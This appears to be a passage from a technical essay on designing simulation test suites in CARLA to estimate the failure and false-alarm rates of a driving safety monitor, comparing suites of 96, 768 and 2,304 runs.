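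Norden and colleagues found roughly one failure per 10,000 simulations. At about 20 metres per second, they estimated that this equals one failure per 2,000 km (1,250 miles). Random sampling would take about a million simulations to measure this rate with a typical error of 10%. In the most dangerous situations, the researchers' full method needed about a hundredth as many simulations as random sampling for the same precision.

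But the estimate depends on the weather they assumed. Their formulas produce rain in about 42% of simulations and never produce night. They also set the wetness of the road independently of the rain, so heavy rain can fall on an almost dry road. Suppose the system failed 1.8 times per 10,000 simulations in rain and 0.42 times in dry weather, which averages to about 1 per 10,000 with rain in 42% of them. In a place where it rains 10% of the time, the same system would fail about 0.56 times per 10,000. The estimate also depends on how they assumed other drivers behave.

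A team should therefore keep results from random routes and results from the search in separate tables. It can find weaknesses with the search, repair them, and then measure the improvement on new random routes.

### Cost, realism and endless conditions

A broad suite takes many hours of computing time, but a team doesn't need to repeat it after every change, since it can use a few fixed routes during development. If each run takes ten minutes, 768 runs take 128 hours on one computer, or 16 hours on eight. By comparison, one official leaderboard evaluation of InterFuser took 150 hours. The full 2,304 runs would take 384 hours on one computer.

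A more serious objection is that good results in a simulator may not carry over to real roads. Norden and colleagues tested OpenPilot without radar because CARLA had no radar model at the time, although most cars running OpenPilot used radar. They note that radar might have prevented some of the crashes in their tests. A simulator that leaves out effects such as slippery wet roads can also make a system look safer than it is.

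The team can check the most important of these effects directly. Before the main test, it should measure stopping distances and LiDAR returns in each weather setting and compare them with measurements from a real car. It can then repeat a few scenarios on a test track, including some in which the monitor failed in simulation. Recordings from real roads can provide evidence about false alarms. Until it has made these comparisons, the team should limit its claim to CARLA. If faulty logic in the monitor causes a crash in simulation, that logic is still worth fixing, because it would also run in a real car.

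The third objection is that no suite can test every condition. Liang and colleagues calculate that a test car and five other vehicles can be arranged in 2.5 × 10¹⁵ ways on Town04's 372 starting points, even without varying their speeds or adding pedestrians. No team could run more than a tiny fraction of these.

Estimating a failure rate doesn't require testing every possible scenario. If 59 randomly drawn scenarios produce no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 5% whether there are a thousand possible scenarios or a quadrillion. The number of scenarios is a much stronger objection to a claim that the monitor never fails. A combination that causes a crash once in a million drives will almost certainly be missing from a random sample of 768 runs, and a search may not find it either. This is one reason manufacturers also have to monitor cars after release.

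### A suite for a limited budget

A team limited to about 100 runs should cut routes per town before it cuts towns. With 24 routes in total, eight towns with three routes each give a more precise average than four towns with six. Each town could have two routes with hazards and one without. Running every route on a dry day and a rainy night, with the layer on and off and one seed, takes 24 × 2 × 2 = 96 runs.

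The table compares this suite with the two larger plans. The margins use the same assumed spreads and correlation as before, with a t-interval for eight towns. The miss-rate bounds assume that the monitor catches every hazard and that hazards are independent.

| | 96 runs | 768 runs | 2,304 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes with hazards | 16 | 72 | 72 |
| 95% margin for the layer's average effect on the driving score | ±10 points | ±6 points | ±6 points |
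| Upper bound on the miss rate, overall | 17% | 4% | 4% |
| Upper bound in one weather setting | 17% | 12% | 4% |
| Upper bound in one town | 78% | 28% | 28% |

The small suite would probably detect an effect as large as ARGUS's gain of 22.9 points on Bench2Drive, but not one as small as the 4.7 points that LMDrive seemed to lose with causal narration and a safety layer. If the monitor missed no hazards in the test, the team could claim that it misses at most 17% of these kinds of hazard in the simulated towns. The team could not make a useful claim about any single town, about fog, or about whether rain or darkness caused a problem.

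Driving the eight hazard-free routes in both weather settings with the layer on, at two minutes per route, would give the team about half an hour of data. Even with no false alarms in that time, the upper bound on the false alarm rate would still be between five and six per hour. Another three hours of hazard-free driving with the layer on, spread over the eight towns, would lower the bound to less than one per hour if there were still no false alarms. This may be the best use of any time left over.
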